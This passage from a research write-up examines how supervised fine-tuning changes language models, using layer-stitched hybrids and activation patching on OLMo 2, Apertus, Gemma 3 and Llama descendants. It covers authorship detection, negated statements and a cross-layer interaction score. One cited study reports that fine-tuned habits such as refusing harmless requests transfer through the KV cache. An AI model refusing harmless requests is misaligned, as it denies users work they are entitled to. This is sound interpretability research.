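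The models are OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, each with 32 layers. Their developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training, and for both of these changes the later stages added little to what SFT had done. Laubrock therefore built the hybrids from a base model and the SFT model trained from it, rather than from two models fine-tuned from the same base. Laubrock counts layers from 1, so layers 1 to 8 are the first quarter.

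### What d′ measures

In the authorship task, the model reads a German text and a question asking whether a human or an AI wrote it. Laubrock does not let the model write an answer, but compares the probabilities of the two possible answer words:

dv = log P("AI") − log P("human")

The score is averaged over two versions of the prompt that name the options in opposite orders. A graded score is necessary because the literal answers hardly vary. In 23 of 36 conditions across all the models in the study, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. But a model that always answers "human" may still lean further towards "AI" when an AI wrote the text.

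The sensitivity d′ expresses how well these scores separate the two kinds of text. Suppose we draw one AI text and one human text at random. The AUC is the probability that the AI text has the higher score, and

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the model orders the pairs no better than a coin toss, d′ is 0. A d′ of 1 means that it orders 76% of them correctly, and a negative d′ means that it tends to give the human text the higher "AI" score. A general preference for one answer shifts all scores equally and leaves d′ unchanged. The number of texts sets a maximum, which is 4.15 for 300 pairs of statements.

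### Textbook summaries: the early layers decide

The first set of texts covers 119 chapters of German textbooks in biology, psychology and business administration. Each chapter has a human summary from the book and one by ChatGPT. A simple classifier based on word frequencies orders at least 99% of the pairs correctly, so the texts contain plenty of clues, but the models make little use of them in their answers. The Apertus base model scored +0.43, which corresponds to 62% of pairs in the right order, and the SFT model scored −0.04. OLMo 2 went from −0.12, which is roughly chance, to −0.50, which shows a clear tendency to get the order wrong.

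Apertus scored +0.59 when its first eight layers came from the base model and the other 24 from the SFT model. It scored −0.50 when the sources were swapped, so the first eight layers affected the score more than the other 24 did. In OLMo 2, taking the first 16 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model brought the score back to −0.01. Taking just the first six from the SFT model and the rest from the base model was enough to lower it to −0.48. Finer cuts showed that the change built up gradually, over layers 3 to 8 in Apertus and layers 1 to 14 in OLMo 2.

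If SFT had only changed how the model words a finished judgment, the upper layers would have decided the result. The finding also doesn't fit a general rule that the first layers have no effect. Zheng and colleagues found that the first quarter of their code model had almost no effect, but the first quarter of Apertus accounts for the decline. The type of comparison may explain some of this difference, because changes shared by two sibling models cancel out, while a comparison between a parent and its child includes every change.

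A layer's attention and MLP blocks both contribute. When Laubrock put only the base model's attention blocks into the first eight layers of the Apertus SFT model, d′ rose from −0.04 to +0.17, a gain of 0.21. The base model's MLP blocks alone raised it to +0.18, a gain of 0.22. Exchanging both gave a gain of 0.63, so about a third of the total appears only when the attention and MLP blocks come from the same checkpoint. This is a rough estimate because each value is quite uncertain. In the first 16 layers of OLMo 2, the MLP blocks alone produced nearly all of the gain, raising d′ from −0.50 to −0.09, while the attention blocks alone raised it only to −0.35.

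When Laubrock paraphrased the question, the fully trained OLMo 2 judged the summaries slightly better than its base model did (by 0.18), rather than worse. The OLMo 2 hybrids therefore locate a change in how the model answers one form of the question. The decline in Apertus persisted under other wordings.

### Chat messages: removal works, insertion does not

Laubrock ran the same test on chat messages cut to 25 words, 61 written by students and 239 by AI models. SFT lowered Apertus's score from −0.23 to −0.73 and raised OLMo 2's from −0.07 to +0.38.

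Replacing the early SFT layers with base layers still removed most of the effect. Replacing the first eight returned Apertus to −0.27, which undid 92% of the change, and replacing the first four lowered OLMo 2 to +0.10. Putting early SFT layers into the base model did very little. With eight SFT layers, Apertus scored −0.31, which reproduced 16% of the change, and OLMo 2 stayed at −0.07. The effect appeared only with 16 SFT layers, when Apertus scored −0.70 and OLMo 2 scored +0.27.

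The early layers were therefore necessary for the change but not sufficient. In Apertus, the SFT versions of layers 1 to 8 lowered the score by 0.08 on their own, and the SFT versions of the other 24 layers lowered it by 0.04. The remaining 0.38 of the 0.50 drop occurred only when both sets were combined. Since the first 16 SFT layers were nearly enough to produce the full drop, most of the later layers' contribution to this interaction must come from layers 9 to 16. An experimenter who only inserted SFT layers would have attributed the change to layers 9 to 16, while one who only removed them would have attributed it to layers 1 to 8.

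### Negated statements: the middle layers carry the repair

The second task uses public data in English. For example, "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is a true negated statement. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in a single fact. Both base models answered "False" almost every time. On the 300 pairs that Laubrock used for stitching, graded scores gave a d′ of 0.63 for OLMo 2 and −0.87 for Apertus, so Apertus tended to rate the false statements as truer than the true ones. After SFT, d′ was 3.20 for OLMo 2 and 4.15, the maximum, for Apertus.

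Both base models had the necessary information, since a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states) could correctly classify every negated statement as true or false. Laubrock also applied a probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", to the negated ones. It sorted them the wrong way round, as if the "not" were absent, which hints at what went wrong in the base models. After SFT, the same kind of probe sorted them correctly. Laubrock did not test whether the base models' answers followed this pattern statement by statement.

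In this task, the early layers could come from the base model without loss. Eight base layers under SFT layers gave 4.15 in Apertus and 3.76 in OLMo 2. Apertus fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94, about the base model's level, with 16. OLMo 2 fell to 0.38 with 16 base layers. In the opposite direction, eight SFT layers under base layers raised Apertus from −0.87 to 1.21, and 12 raised it to 4.15. Laubrock concludes that the repair involves layers 9 to 16, with some contribution from the layers below.

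The two directions give slightly different locations for the repair within this range. In Apertus, the first 12 SFT layers are enough for a perfect score, so the SFT versions of layers 13 to 16 seem unnecessary. Yet when the first 12 layers come from the base model, the SFT layers above them still achieve 44% of the repair. Layers 9 to 12 and the layers above them can apparently produce some of the same repair, but this overlap doesn't show once the score has reached its maximum.

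### One pair of checkpoints, several locations

The cut after layer 8 in Apertus allows a direct comparison, because Laubrock tested it in both directions on all three sets of texts:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | Textbook summaries | Chat messages | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | +0.43 | −0.23 | −0.87 |
| base | SFT | +0.59 | −0.27 | +4.15 |
| SFT | base | −0.50 | −0.31 | +1.21 |
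| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.73 | +4.15 |

Every column describes the same four networks. On the textbook summaries, d′ is clearly positive whenever layers 1 to 8 come from the base model, and zero or below when they come from the SFT model. On the chat messages, the large drop occurs only when both parts come from the SFT model. On the negated statements, the SFT version of layers 9 to 32 is enough for a perfect score. Which layers carry the effect of SFT therefore depends on the behaviour, and the answer differs even between authorship judgments on summaries and on chat messages.

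Besides asking for different judgments, the two tasks use different languages (German for authorship, English for truth) and texts of very different lengths. Language or length could affect which layers matter, and Laubrock did not try English prompts for authorship. But language can't explain the difference between the summaries and the chat messages, since both are in German and come with the same question.

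The training data suggest one possible reason for the different effects of SFT. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. A search of a sample of Apertus's data had similar results. SFT may therefore have repaired the models' handling of negation by teaching it fairly directly, and worsened their authorship judgments as a side effect of training on other things. A keyword search can miss requests, and Laubrock treats the result as consistent with this explanation, not as proof of it.

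If a side effect and an intended improvement depend on different layers, a hybrid might keep the improvement without the side effect. For example, the hybrid in the second row of the table has the best score on the summaries and retains the full repair of negation. Laubrock suggests that stitching might repair side effects this way, but has not tested whether such a hybrid would still follow instructions as well as the SFT model.

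Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, also found that the accuracy and the language of a model's reasoning depend on different layers. They fine-tuned copies of a 36-layer base model to reason at length in different languages. The English copy was the strongest, so they moved blocks of ten layers from it into the French copy and measured both the accuracy and the language of the reasoning. The model almost always kept reasoning in French when the block lay within layers 0 to 22 (counting from 0), but stopped when the block extended higher. Accuracy improved only when the block included the middle of the stack. Moving layers 13 to 22 improved accuracy and kept the reasoning in French.

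In that pair, the choice of language therefore depends on layers above the middle, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed this. The boundary also varies by language. When the researchers moved layers 13 to 22 into the Chinese copy, about 60% of its reasoning switched to English partway through, so they had to stop at layer 20.

### Hybrids outside the range of their endpoints

The Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 on the summaries is worse than both of the models it comes from. Expressed as a transferred share, its eight SFT layers moved 198% of the difference between the endpoints. With only the first SFT layer under 31 base layers, Apertus scored +0.73, far better than both endpoints. As SFT layers replace base layers from the bottom, d′ goes from +0.43 up to +0.73, down to −0.50 and finally to −0.04. These three steps are −64%, 262% and −98% of the total change. They add up to 100%,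 but none of them can sensibly be called the share of the change that those layers carry.

On the summaries, 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids scored reliably above or below both endpoints, by up to 0.46, as did 4 of the 18 OLMo 2 hybrids, by up to 0.15. Neighbouring hybrids share most of their layers and Laubrock tested them all on the same texts, so these ten results are not independent. Still, such overshoot is too common here to dismiss as one or two odd results.

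Overshoot can have a harmless cause. If SFT made a judgment worse through its changes to the lower layers and better through its changes to the upper ones, a hybrid with only one set of changes must overshoot. The four Apertus models fit this description. Exchanging layers 1 to 8 for their SFT versions lowers d′ by 0.93 or 0.63, and exchanging layers 9 to 32 raises it by 0.16 or 0.46, depending on which version of the other layers is used. Activation patching has a similar problem. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes attention heads that consistently work against the correct answer. Restoring the helpful parts of a model without these heads can seem to recover more than the full performance.

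A hybrid can also combine the strengths of its endpoints. The Swahili hybrid of Lasbordes and colleagues averaged 69.1% on five benchmarks in Swahili, compared with 67.0% for the Swahili model and 38.0% for the English one. The English model reasons well but was not fine-tuned in Swahili, so one would expect its middle layers to be more useful inside a model that was. In all five languages tested, the hybrid outscored both of its source models, though in French it beat the English model by only half a point.

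The two halves of a hybrid may instead fit together badly and produce behaviour unrelated to what training changed. Laubrock found no general damage, since every hybrid predicted ordinary text well. But the Apertus hybrid that scored −0.50 assigned only 39% of its probability to the two answer words, compared with 68% for the base model and 83% for the SFT model, so it handled this prompt differently from both endpoints. The jump to +0.73 with a single SFT layer is also hard to explain by opposing effects of training, because SFT would have had to improve the judgment considerably in layer 1 and then more than cancel that improvement by layer 8.

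As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on a judgment that SFT had changed little, the truth of plain statements about diverse facts. Apertus scored 1.37 before SFT and 1.60 after, and OLMo 2 scored 1.78 and 1.74. None of the 14 Apertus hybrids and only one of the 14 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside the range between their two source checkpoints, and the largest deviation was 0.08. Stitching therefore does not disturb the models' judgments in general.

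Laubrock considers this control incomplete because the two tasks differ in a second respect. On the plain statements, the models are far from chance and put most of their probability on the two answer words. On the textbook summaries, they are close to chance, so a small disturbance can reorder the texts. In the Apertus base model, the average AI summary scored only 0.15 nats higher than the average human one. A bad fit that shifted the two kinds of text by 0.15 nats relative to each other could double or erase this difference. The control therefore doesn't establish whether hybrids overshoot because SFT changed the judgment or because the judgment is near chance. That would require testing a near-chance judgment that SFT left unchanged, which Laubrock did not do.

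Other results suggest that neither explanation is complete. The models' judgments of the chat messages are also not far from chance, and SFT did change them, yet no hybrid scored outside the range of the two models it combines. On the negated statements, OLMo 2 with eight base layers had a d′ of 3.76, above the SFT model's 3.20, although both values are very far from chance. This gap looks larger than it is because d′ stretches the scale near its upper end. The hybrid ordered 99.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.8% for the SFT model.

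The overshoot does not greatly weaken the finding about early layers, because the results from the hybrids that restored the base model's judgment do not depend on it. The 95% interval for the Apertus score of +0.59 runs from 0.41 to 0.80, which includes the base model's level, as does the interval for the OLMo 2 hybrid with 16 base layers. OLMo 2 with six SFT layers also scored almost exactly the same as the SFT model. The early layers clearly matter for this judgment, but the exact share attributed to them in Apertus is not meaningful.

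### Which token positions hold the difference

Laubrock tested whether SFT changed how the model processes the text or how it processes the question about it. The test patched activations between the checkpoints at selected positions, for example only at the text's tokens or only at the tokens after it.

In the authorship task, the Apertus base model's score stayed at +0.43 when it received the SFT model's layer-16 states for the summary, but fell to −0.42 when it received the states for the question and answer cue that follow the summary. In the other direction, giving the SFT model the base model's states at these later positions raised its score from −0.04 to +0.41. OLMo 2 behaved in the same way. By the middle of the stack, then, the checkpoints differed at the positions where the model was preparing its answer, and no longer in how they represented the summary.

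Patching the states of the summary at 12 different layers never transferred the difference in OLMo 2. In Apertus, it transferred 22 to 46% of the difference at layers 2 to 12 when the base model received the states, and nothing from layer 14 onward. Patching the instruction at the start of the prompt, which already mentions that the author is either a human or an AI, also transferred part of the difference in the lower layers of both models.

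The negated statements gave the most surprising result. In hybrids, the two models had looked alike, with the repair around layers 9 to 16. Patching by position showed that they differ. The OLMo 2 base model received states from the SFT model either at the statement or at the positions after it, and these are the shares of the repair that came across:

| Layer | States of the statement | States after the statement |
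|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Using the SFT model's states for the statement alone at layer 12, with all other positions and all later layers from the base model, raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, compared with 3.09 for the full SFT model (on a smaller set of 100 pairs). The base model's upper layers could therefore use a well-represented negated statement, and SFT mainly had to supply the representation. From layer 14 to layer 16, the difference between the models moves to the positions after the statement, and by layer 20 the final position alone carries 89% of it. The shares for the statement and for the positions after it add up to more than 100% at layers 12 to 16 because either set of positions can supply some of the same information.

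In Apertus, the states of the statement transferred at most 23% of the repair, while the states after it transferred 46% at layer 6 and 96% at layer 10. So the Apertus SFT model differs mainly in how it processes the answer instruction and cue, and much less in how it represents the statement.

The question came before the statement in these prompts, so OLMo 2 might have represented the statement differently only because the question was already in its context. Laubrock tested this by moving the question to the end. A token can't take in information from later ones, so the question could no longer affect the statement's states. Those states still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated statements in general.

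Laubrock extended the patching to two Gemma 3 models, comparing each base model with its final version because no SFT checkpoint was available. In both, the positions after the statement accounted for the whole repair from about half depth. In earlier layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, insertion and removal gave very different results. Patching the trained model's statement states into the base model transferred at most 19% of the repair, but patching the base model's statement states into the trained model removed almost all of it. The trained model's statement states were therefore necessary for the better answers but far from sufficient. Both Gemma base models put little probability on "True" and "False", so these results are less certain than those for OLMo 2 and Apertus.

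A related method gives similar evidence about which parts of a prompt carry fine-tuned behaviour. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the saved attention keys and values (the KV cache) between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, for 12 behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the base model generated its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache, it usually adopted habits such as always replying in German or refusing harmless requests. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly did not transfer. A few tokens had a disproportionate effect, including the last token of the prompt and some chat template tokens. Laubrock's prompts had no chat template, but the difference still collected after the text, so the template tokens may matter mainly because they are where the model prepares its answer.

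### Carrying a difference and computing it

Laubrock uses these results to draw a distinction that applies to every stitching experiment. If a block of weights brings a new behaviour into another network, the block carries the difference between the checkpoints, but it does not necessarily compute the judgment that changed. Early layers might only write a slightly different description of the question into the residual stream. Later layers, with identical weights in both networks, could then respond to different features of the text and produce a different answer. Exchanging the early layers would switch the behaviour, even though the comparison of human and AI style happened in much later layers.

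The Apertus results on textbook summaries are an example of this. Putting eight base layers under SFT layers restores the good judgment, with a score of +0.59, the same as patching all positions at layer 8. Patching base states into only the positions after the summary gives between 0.09 and 0.31 at layers 6 to 12. At layer 8, then, part of the base model's contribution is still in the states of the summary and the instruction. Attention in the later layers, which are SFT layers in this hybrid, has to move that part to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

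A patch at one layer has a similar limit. At layer 16, the states at the positions after a statement contain everything those positions have gathered from it so far. Patching them shows that the difference has reached those positions, but not whether it arose there or in the statement. Laubrock proposes separating the two by exchanging the statement's states at all layers up to a certain depth at once, but has not done this. Running the donor's weights only at the statement's tokens could also test this. Stitching and patching also don't confirm each other as independent methods would, since a hybrid with a single cut is a patch of all positions.

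Researchers met a similar problem when they tried to edit facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether edits to GPT-J worked best in the layers where causal tracing, a form of activation patching, indicated that a fact was stored. The editing methods tried to overwrite the fact by changing the MLP weights of a chosen layer. Their success was statistically unrelated to the tracing results, and they worked well even in layers where tracing found little. A layer can therefore be a good place to change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally produce the behaviour there.

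Results from image models are a reason not to read too much into a hybrid that works. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched models trained on different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into working image classifiers. They used trained connectors, which can learn to translate arbitrary clusters into inputs the upper layers can use. Laubrock's hybrids have no connector, so that explanation doesn't apply to them. But a sensible response from the upper layers to a foreign input still does not prove that the input contains the same information as their usual one. Zhou combined lower and upper layers in all four ways to test a separate question, whether the upper layers depend on their own lower layers.

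## Whether a late-layer change works without the earlier layers it was trained with

Fine-tuning usually changes lower and upper layers together. The upper layers may still work just as well on the base model's states, or they may come to rely on something that only the fine-tuned lower layers provide. For instance, the early SFT layers that Laubrock put into a base model hardly affected its judgments of chat messages until more SFT layers were added. Zhou measured this kind of dependence in a range of published models, then tried to produce it by changing a single feature of the training data.

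### Four combinations and one difference

Zhou takes a base model B and a descendant D that someone fine-tuned from it, and cuts both at the same layer, usually about 60% of the way up. Either model can supply the layers below the cut, and either can supply the layers above it. That makes four combinations: the two original models and two hybrids. For each one, Zhou measures how strongly it prefers the descendant's choice of next token to the base model's choice:

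Y = logit(token that D chose) − logit(token that B chose)

Each one-logit increase multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by about 2.7. In the formulas below, the first letter in brackets gives the source of the lower layers, and the second gives the source of the upper layers.

Late-layer effect on base states: Δ_B = Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)

Late-layer effect on the descendant's own states: Δ_D = Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)

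Interaction: C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is zero, the descendant's upper layers shift the output toward its token by the same amount whichever model's lower layers supply their input. If C is positive, the shift is larger when the upper layers receive the states they were trained with. If C is negative, the shift is smaller with those states, as happens when the lower layers have already produced part of it.

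OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, is a simple example. On mathematical prompts, its upper layers added 3.43 logits to the preference when they ran on the base model's states, and 3.28 logits when they ran on their own model's states. The difference, C, is −0.15. The upper layers therefore multiplied the odds by about 31 and 26 respectively, so their effect barely depended on the lower layers they were trained with.

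Written out in full, the interaction is

C = Y(D, D) − Y(D, B) − Y(B, D) + Y(B, B)

The formula is symmetric in the two hybrids, so C also measures how much the effect of the *lower* layers depends on which model supplies the upper ones. A large C shows that the two parts work better together than apart, but not which part adapted to the other, because training adjusted both at once.

### Why the score is taken at the first disagreement

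When two models generate text freely, their outputs soon diverge. Their internal states then differ partly because the models are processing different tokens, and the states no longer line up position by position. Zhou avoids this by giving both models the same prompt and taking each model's most likely next token. If the tokens match, the token is added to the text and the process repeats. At the first disagreement, both models have still processed the same text, so the state at every position can be transferred from one to the other. Y compares the two tokens on which the models disagree.

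This choice selects points where fine-tuning made a visible difference. At these points D prefers its own token and B prefers the other, which almost guarantees a gap between the endpoints but doesn't determine how that gap divides between lower layers, upper layers and their interaction. The results describe only prompts on which the models disagree within the permitted length, because the others are excluded.

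Zhou also scored a randomly chosen later disagreement, where the interaction was 56% as large as at the first disagreement. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at a position before the models diverged, the interaction was only 3% as large. So the tokens alone do not create the interaction, but C is larger when measured at first disagreements than it would be at typical ones.

### Published models differ widely

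Zhou compared seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, a mix of factual questions, reasoning problems, formatting requests, conversation and safety tests. The upper part began at layer 19 of the 32 layers, counting from 0.

| Descendant | Training | C in logits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | SFT on mathematics | −0.54 |
| Tulu SFT | first stage of the Tulu assistant | +0.46 |
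| R1-Distill | imitation of a reasoning model | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | Meta's own assistant | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | general assistant | +1.65 |
| Tulu DPO | Tulu after its second stage | +1.73 |
| Tulu Final | Tulu after all stages | +2.20 |

The upper layers of both OpenMath2 and Tulu Final have a large effect on their own model's states. OpenMath2's upper layers keep their effect on the base model's states, while Tulu Final's lose much of it. An experiment that measured the effect only on each model's own states would miss this difference.

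The three Tulu checkpoints come from one training pipeline, and C rises at each stage, most during DPO. Part of the rise may come from what is being scored, because each checkpoint first disagrees with the base model at different places and over different tokens. The stages also differ in data, reward and length of training, so these results don't establish that preference training makes early and late layers more dependent on each other. Zhou treats the ranking as a source of hypotheses and makes no causal claim about any of the training recipes.

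For the main result, Zhou used five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, each from a different family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts were assistant conversations, formatting requests and safety tests, and they yielded 2,982 usable disagreements. On average, the upper layers of the instruction-tuned models added 0.76 logits when run on the base models' states and 2.44 logits when run on the instruction-tuned models' own states. The difference, C, is +1.68, with a 95% interval from 1.60 to 1.76. It was positive in all five families, from +1.25 in Llama to +2.53 in Mistral.

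An increase of 0.76 logits roughly doubles the odds, and an increase of 2.44 logits multiplies them by more than eleven. Replacing the base model's upper layers with the instruction-tuned ones changed the most likely token about as often on base states (48.6% of cases) as on the tuned model's own states (52.9%). On the tuned model's states, the new token was nearly always the one the instruction-tuned model had chosen (51.3% of all cases). On base states, the replacement produced that token in only 22.3% of cases and changed the top token to some other one in another 26%.

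These other tokens are a reason for caution about the word "dependence". C rises whenever the upper layers do badly on base states, which may happen because they lack a specific signal that the tuned lower layers would have provided, or because they handle unfamiliar input poorly. Laubrock's hybrids that fell outside the range of their endpoints raised the same doubt.

Two models that Zhou trained for comparison are evidence against a general misfit. They also started from Llama-3.1-8B, but Zhou continued the pretraining of one on code and the other on biomedical text. Both learned from this training, improving at predicting unseen text from their fields by 4.7% and 4.8% respectively. On the common prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical one, so changing weights throughout a model is evidently not enough to produce an interaction. On text from their own fields,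 C was +0.03 and +0.28, which suggests that the biomedical model's late layers had come to depend somewhat on its earlier ones when processing biomedical text. However, both models had changed less than a full assistant does, and a misfit might appear only after larger changes.

### A value near zero can mean two things

OpenMath2's C is near zero on mathematical prompts because two large effects are almost equal. C would also be near zero if the upper layers had no effect in either case, so Zhou recommends reporting Δ_B next to C.

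The second possibility arises in Dalton's (2026) study of addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, which compared an SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B with the final version after DPO and RL. The main question was whether the models keep track of carries, the digits passed from one column to the next. Probes could read the carries from the internal states of both checkpoints with similar accuracy. Dalton then copied states between matched problems with opposite carries, at layer 27 and over the eight tokens before the model worked out the column. If the models used the carry at that point, one known digit of the answer should have changed. In 64 pairs, copying the states never produced the complete answer that the other carry required.

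An exploratory test on 15 pairs crossed the two checkpoints, so that either could supply the states and either could process them. The interaction was −0.025 nats, with an interval from −0.084 to 0.030. The patch barely affected the answer, so there was hardly an effect for the interaction to modify. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the two checkpoints' layers depend on each other, even though the small interaction resembles that of OpenMath2, where the upper layers work equally well on either model's states.

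### The same answers, requested in words or in codes

The published models differ in too many ways to show what makes late layers depend on early ones, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how the request for an answer format was worded. Each model learned to answer a short problem in one of four formats: plain, as a JSON object, inside an XML field, or spelled backwards. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary language, while the other received an invented code word, such as DAX, that always stood for the same format.

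Zhou trained both models on the same 1,928 answers and computed the loss on the answers alone. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. Both models followed the requested format in at least 99.8% of tests, so they appeared from their output to have learned the same thing.

The base model already encodes the meaning of "answer in JSON", so its lower layers can produce states that the fine-tuned upper layers can use. It has no learned meaning for DAX, so some of the layers must learn one during fine-tuning. The upper layers could do this alone, since the base model's states still encode which code word was in the prompt. If the lower layers learned the meaning, the upper layers would not work without them, and C would be larger for the codes than for ordinary language.

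Zhou tested this on two base models with three random seeds each, using 117 new problems in all four formats:

| Base model | Seed | C, ordinary language | C, codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
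| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama. If the codes made no difference, the chance of six rises out of six would be 1 in 64. The size of the effect in Zhou's experiment is much less certain than its direction. It varies by a factor of about three between seeds on either model, and with only three seeds, a conventional 95% confidence interval for either average would include zero.

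On Llama, five of the six values of C are negative, meaning that the fine-tuned upper layers increased the preference for the target token more when they ran on the base model's states than on states from their own lower layers. With seed 60, the codes raised C from −4.55 to −2.45, but a negative value still doesn't show that the upper layers depend on their own lower layers. A more natural reading is that the upper and lower layers could each supply some of the same preference, and that this overlap shrank when the request came in code. On Qwen, all six values are positive, which fits the simpler description that the upper layers depend on the lower layers they were trained with.

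The size of the shift also depends on the competing token, because Y compares the first token of the correct answer with an alternative. At first, Zhou took the alternative from the base model's response to each version's own prompt. The two prompts produced the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases, so the two versions were usually scored against different tokens. Zhou then switched to a common alternative, taken from a prompt that didn't request a format, and rescored the one run that had used the old rule. When the score uses only the logit of the correct answer's first token, the shift is still 4.13 on Llama but falls to 2.15 on Qwen, with an interval that begins just above zero. More than half of the Qwen shift therefore comes from the competing token's logit.

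Despite this uncertainty, the experiment shows that two models can give the same answers equally reliably but divide the computation between their layers differently, and that the wording of the request during training is enough to cause the difference. Hybrids of published models could not have shown this.

### What the checks exclude

A positive C could have causes other than cooperation between layers, such as a mismatch between the two models' coordinates. But neither rotating one model's coordinates to match the other's nor switching to the base model's normalization and output head changed C much. The rotation does not rule out a mismatch that varies from text to text or one that a rotation cannot express.

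The main test gives instruction-tuned models a bare prompt without their usual chat template, which may make their layers interact unusually. Zhou repeated the measurement on texts that the two models had written separately. C was +1.51 on the instruction-tuned model's own text and +1.49 on the base model's. Both values are somewhat smaller than 1.68, but they show that the interaction doesn't require the shared prompt.

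The result also holds when the cut is made at other depths. Zhou varied the depth on a fixed set of disagreements. Averaged over the five families, C was 1.67 with a cut at 40% depth, 1.80 at 50% and 1.69 at 60%. It fell to 0.84 at 90%, and to 0.34 when only the last layer was swapped. C was positive in every family at every cut, so even the final layer has more effect on states from its own model than on states from the other model.

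The peak at half depth does not by itself show that the middle layers are special, because a curve of this kind has to fall at both ends. With the cut above the last layer, no upper layers remain to exchange, so C is exactly zero. With the cut below the first layer, the two lower parts differ only in their embedding tables. We should therefore expect a maximum somewhere in between even if all layers cooperate equally. The upper part in the main test also extends well beyond the last few layers. In the 64-layer model it runs from layer 38 to layer 63, so it includes ten of the layers that Zheng and colleagues counted as the middle of their code model.

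### A preference for one token is not a behaviour

Y measures the choice of a single token. The hybrids never generate full answers, and a slightly stronger preference for one token may not change the text a model produces.

In the first of two tests on longer text, Zhou had four instruction-tuned Llama descendants and their base model each write a short continuation after the descendant's token. All four combinations of layers then scored both continuations by log probability. C rose from 1.50 with no further tokens to 2.71 with eight. Many cases dropped out along the way, but those that remained had started at 1.17, so the interaction did grow with the length of the text. When Zhou shuffled the continuations, C was still 0.87, so about a third of the value does not depend on which continuation belongs to which prompt. The hybrids still only scored text that whole models had written.

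In the second step, Zhou tested how much one token affects the final answer on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. At the first disagreement, the instruction-tuned model continued from either its own token or the base model's, then finished the solution by itself. Meta's assistant solved 74.9% of the problems from its own token and 71.7% from the base model's. Tulu Final solved 80.9% and 78.4%. Changing a single token therefore lowered accuracy by 3.2 and 2.5 points, a real but small effect. The test involved no hybrids, so it can't show whether a hybrid of these models would solve the problems. Testing that would require letting the hybrids write, as Zheng and colleagues did with their code models.

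### Strong early layers, weak late layers

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) includes a small stitching test on a 28-layer code model fine-tuned to follow a sequence of moves between eight states. Part of each state depends on the order of the moves, so the model cannot just count them. One version learned to write down the current state after every move. When the researchers altered its internal record of the state but left the written text alone, it computed the next state from the altered value in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the task. They then combined this version's layers with those of a weaker model. Its early and middle layers could drive the weaker model's late layers, but its late layers could not repair a poor computation from the weaker model's early layers.

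One would expect this if the early layers prepare the state and the late layers only need to read it, but it is not evidence of an interaction. If the strong early layers bring a hybrid fully up to the strong model's level and the strong late layers add nothing, then Y(D, B) equals Y(D, D), Y(B, D) equals Y(B, B), and C is zero. A lopsided pair of hybrids locates the difference in the lower part, whereas a positive C means that the combined effect of the two parts is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

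Shih and colleagues give no scores or cut positions for this test, and do not count it among their main evidence. The cut position would matter because, with one of the two sets of rules, most of the effect of an altered state passes through a single attention connection in layer 22. If the cut were above that layer, the strong model's "early and middle layers" would include the step that updates the state, and the weaker model would only have had to read out the result.

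Dalton found a similar pattern in written reasoning. Three checkpoints of Olmo 3 (after SFT, DPO and RL) each wrote out reasoning for addition problems, and each then gave final answers using reasoning from each of the three. Accuracy depended on which checkpoint wrote the reasoning and hardly on which one gave the answer. Reasoning from the RL checkpoint helped even the SFT checkpoint, so the earlier checkpoints could already use whatever RL had improved in the reasoning.

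### What a sweep in one direction misses

A sweep that starts from the base model and adds the descendant's layers from the top produces Y(B, D) at every cut. Together with the base model itself, this gives Δ_B. A sweep that adds them from the bottom produces Y(D, B), which gives Δ_D. In Zhou's five families, an experimenter would attribute 0.76 logits to the upper layers using only the first sweep, and 2.44 using only the second. With OpenMath2 on mathematical prompts, the two estimates would nearly agree. The experimenter can't tell from either curve alone whether the estimates agree, just as a single sweep over the three-block example did not reveal its joint effect.

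Transferring single components in only one direction has the same limitation. *Weight Patching* moves heads and neurons from an instruction-tuned model into its base. The results suggest that components in shallow layers introduce the signal that an instruction is present, attention heads in the middle layers collect it, and later components turn it into a response. If that is right, many late components should do little inside a base model, because they don't receive the signal they respond to. Their weights could still matter a great deal inside the tuned model, but we would have to remove them there to find out.

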